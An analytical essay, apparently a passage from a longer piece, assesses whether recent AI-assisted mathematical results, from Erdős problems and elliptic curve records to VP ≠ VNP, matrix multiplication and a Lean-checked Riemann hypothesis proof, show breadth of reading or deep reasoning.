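The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president of OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this a serious misrepresentation. He lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Weil deleted the post.

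This is a clear case of breadth, because someone had already solved each of the ten problems. The search was still useful, since an old paper may settle a problem without mentioning Erdős or using the same terms, and a specialist could miss it for decades.

The next results were new proofs rather than solutions found in the literature. In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes as the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. In October it released solutions to 372 major open problems in a single night.

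A problem can stay open because it is too hard for people or because few people have worked on it. Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's system solved under 10% of the problems the company gave it, so the 372 it solved came from more than 3,700. Some of the 372 may have needed only a month's work by a competent specialist. Solving problems that many experts had attacked for decades is better evidence of deep reasoning.

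### Records set with an old technique

An elliptic curve is the set of points that satisfy an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. Number theorists look for points on it whose coordinates are both fractions. The curve's rank is the number of independent families of such points, and most curves have a rank of 0 or 1.

In 2006 Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve with a rank of at least 28, and in 2024 he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the engineer Ava Howell used Claude to reach 30 and then 31. Bischoff writes in *Anthropic's AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that they needed only a fairly simple prompt, though both knew the field well. By November the record was 32.

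All of the new curves came from a technique that Elkies introduced in 2006, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. The technique slices a particular surface so that many of the slices are curves of high rank. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist who found several more surfaces of this kind, estimates that he and others have searched about 10 billion billion curves. Three of those curves had a rank of at least 32.

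This case comes close to the test of handing over the facts, because Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li found two of those three curves themselves. AI-assisted search produced records faster but did not take the subject beyond what its human experts could do. Lewis Combes, who helped find the third curve, had half expected a new record every week, which would have suggested that someone had an unpublished method for reaching any rank. The weekly records did not come. Combes's collaborator Blair Butler thinks that finding out whether ranks have a limit would take a "genuine new idea".

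The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Alpöge and Claude found in July 2026, is harder to classify. The conjecture held that a polynomial map with a certain property can always be reversed by another polynomial map. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that people could check the result but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Without such a story, we can't tell whether the counterexample came from insight or from a very long search.

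### Old tools in new combinations

Another well-known problem is to find the fewest colors needed to color a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same color. For nearly 70 years mathematicians knew that seven colors are enough and that three are too few. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four by constructing a network of 1,581 points that needs five. OpenAI's October release ruled out five.

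The system showed that if any five-coloring exists, then so does one that is "weakly measurable", which roughly means that its colored regions are regular enough to have an area. It then proved that no weakly measurable five-coloring exists. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had assumed that the system found a bigger network, and regards the proof as a new approach to a problem where search had reached its limits. Mathematicians had studied measurable colorings since at least 1981, but nobody had used them to prove something about all colorings, so the proof is some evidence of deep reasoning.

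A stronger example came on November 23, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. This is an algebraic version of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Both proofs concern two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. If the rows of a 2×2 grid are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, its determinant is *ad* − *bc* and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For an *n*×*n* grid, each quantity has one term for every way of choosing one number from each row and column. For a 20×20 grid, that is about 2.4 billion billion terms. The minus signs in the determinant make shortcuts possible, so a computer can calculate it quickly. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut that uses only addition and multiplication.

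Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least about as fast as

$$2^{(\log_2 n)^{4/3}} = n^{(\log_2 n)^{1/3}}$$

leaving out a constant in the exponent. When log₂ *n* is 1,000, this is *n*¹⁰, and when log₂ *n* is a million, it is *n*¹⁰⁰. Because the power keeps rising, the bound eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*, which is what Valiant had conjectured.

Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof uses a variant of Volker Strassen's asymptotic spectrum to split the problem into two cases. It settles one with an argument about the rank of matrices and the other with diagonalization. Georg Cantor used diagonalization in 1891 to show that no list can contain every infinite sequence of digits. He constructed a sequence that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on.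 The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book", but adds that both proofs first need a highly nontrivial compression step.

Experts on the problem already had these tools, and Fortnow had written a survey of diagonalization in 2000. The experts lacked a way to make the tools work together, and they probably wouldn't have found one by reading more. The best-known research program relied on algebraic geometry, which Anthropic's proof hardly uses. By the test for depth, the proof is much better evidence of deep reasoning than the elliptic curves are. But the test allows the expert unlimited time, and perhaps someone would have found this approach if fewer people had pursued algebraic geometry.

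It is often unclear how much people contributed to such results. The clearest statement comes from Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, who the same day posted a faster algorithm for the classic problem of connecting all the points of a network using links with the lowest total weight. In a passage that Aaronson quotes, they write that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra generated the paper's main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked the argument, then simplified and clarified it. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the same problem.

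### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the number of primes up to *n* is close to what we would expect if each whole number *x* had a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime. According to the hypothesis, the difference is never much more than √*n*. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by not much more than a million.

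In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize such problems because solving them seems to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Tao later speculated, in an interview that Williams cites, that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt by Claude at the hypothesis, which failed but produced a new result about the zeta function, whose zeros the hypothesis describes. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie where Riemann expected, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told TechSpot that the result showed AI doing research rather than "just solving specific problems that are fed into it". The mathematician James Maynard saw no way to get from those approaches to the full hypothesis.

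On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checking programs had accepted it.

In the letter announcing the proof, Alpöge traces it back to Stepanov's proof of a simpler version of the hypothesis, which is about equations in finite number systems. Stepanov's method limits how many solutions such an equation can have. It constructs a polynomial that is zero at every solution several times over, as (*x* − 3)² is at *x* = 3. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats. If each of *N* solutions is a zero *m* times over, then

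$$mN \le D, \quad\text{so}\quad N \le \frac{D}{m}$$

For example, if a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a root repeated ten times at every solution, there are at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians can find the number of repeats, *m*, called the multiplicity, by differentiating the polynomial. Whole numbers have no derivative, so it was unclear what could replace multiplicity in a proof about primes.

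Alpöge had been working on a simplified case that combined two ideas, one of them new, and he steered Claude towards a similar situation for the real problem. This led them to theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. They chained the lifts together, with each lift serving the same purpose as one more repeated zero. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge writes that this suggestion alone would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

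The work took six weeks. Alpöge's timeline begins on October 6 with a determinant based on Stepanov's argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, identifies this as part of OpenAI's release that day, so one starting point was a result from another company's AI. Alpöge supplied the choice of problem, the analogy and years of preparation, but admits little mastery of the more advanced symmetric functions involved. Claude's knowledge of that field was an advantage in breadth, since other mathematicians know it well.

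The proof's length is a poor measure of its depth. Five days later Luke Sernau, with Anthropic colleagues and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. Both versions rely on many published theorems, which Rubinstein (2026) has begun to catalog in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Rubinstein is also writing a guide for human readers, with help from several AI models. Its first 265 pages reduce the proof to thirteen statements but do not prove them. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to work out the main ideas for themselves.

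As Alpöge describes it, the proof contains known techniques from distant fields, a very long chain of steps and some new ideas. The techniques had been in print for decades, and the best number theorists had failed to prove the hypothesis with them. This is strong evidence that Claude and Alpöge together went deeper than earlier authors, but weaker evidence about Claude alone, because we don't know how far it would have got without the analogy.

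Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working without AI on a separate proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 900 pages long, and had shown it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Masullo says the draft is far from ready, and mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, a person could prove the hypothesis from the published literature, and by a strict reading of the test, Claude's proof would show great breadth and speed but not depth.

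### New concepts and unexpected answers

The best evidence that a system invented a concept comes from the proof of the unique games conjecture in the October release. The conjecture implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately, and Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. Such proofs usually depend on a code, a redundant way of writing down a solution so that mistakes can be detected by reading a few symbols. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages in which Moshkovitz says that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, unlike the codes that specialists know.

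The new concept may not have been necessary, since Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code that people already know. But she knew the field as well as almost anyone, and the system had to make the missing piece rather than look it up. This fits the definition of depth better than connecting two published results does.

Multiplying two *n*×*n* matrices takes about *n*^ω operations for large *n*, and computer scientists have tried since the late 1960s to find the smallest possible ω. The schoolbook method gives 3, and many researchers were extremely confident that the true value was 2. But OpenAI proved in October that ω is at most 9/4 and in November that it is exactly 9/4. For matrices with 10,000 rows, *n*³ is a trillion and *n*^(9/4) is a billion. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had not expected proving ω > 2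 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

Denoising can't explain this result, because a vote among confident experts would have favored 2, just as a vote among weak chess players favors a mistake that most of them make. The system had to reason its way to a different answer.

### What prediction contributed

All of these systems had further training after learning to predict text, and many also used a proof checker. Their results show what developers can build on top of a text predictor, but they don't show what prediction alone requires.

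Predicting text taught the systems published theorems and methods of proof, and probably much of their skill at combining them. But it did little to reward proving the new theorems. Mathematicians had widely assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and hundreds of papers and books explored its consequences. A model could predict those texts well from what mathematicians believed, without a proof. For matrix multiplication, having the true answer could even have raised a model's loss on text by researchers who expected the exponent to be 2, unless the model also tracked their beliefs.

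A proof checker accepts a correct proof whatever mathematicians believe, and it also keeps small errors from ruining a long proof. A model that gets each line right 99.99% of the time has about a 0.05% chance of writing a 76,000-line proof without an error. But if a checker flags each bad line as the model writes it, the model can retry that line and will almost certainly finish, provided its overall plan is sound.

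### Proofs that a computer can check

This advantage may not extend to work that no program can check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a widening gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. Williams says models might be able to solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

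The gap also exists within mathematics. A checker can confirm that a proof is correct but not that its explanation is clear, and the explanations have been poor. Moshkovitz found the unique games paper impossible to read without AI help and thought many of its citations were irrelevant. Alpöge tried to turn the Riemann proof into ordinary prose, but the result was more than 250,000 pages long, so he released only the Lean version. People also chose most of the famous problems, and no existing program can tell whether a new question is worth asking.

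P versus NP will test how far this progress goes. In his Computational Complexity post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow predicts that neither a person nor a machine will settle it in his lifetime. A proof that P ≠ NP must show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, including every possible neural network. Fortnow thinks nobody has a good approach, but Aaronson thinks a proof is now close. A commenter on the post argues that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, and that people eventually solved other problems that once looked hopeless.

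Fortnow has underestimated AI before, which gives some reason for caution about such predictions. In 2022 he wrote that AI was far from being able to fill in the details of his informal proofs and verify them. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he failed to imagine that AI would find the proofs itself in less than five years. He still expects P versus NP to need techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. If the problem does need such techniques and an AI finds them, it will be hard to attribute the result to wide reading.
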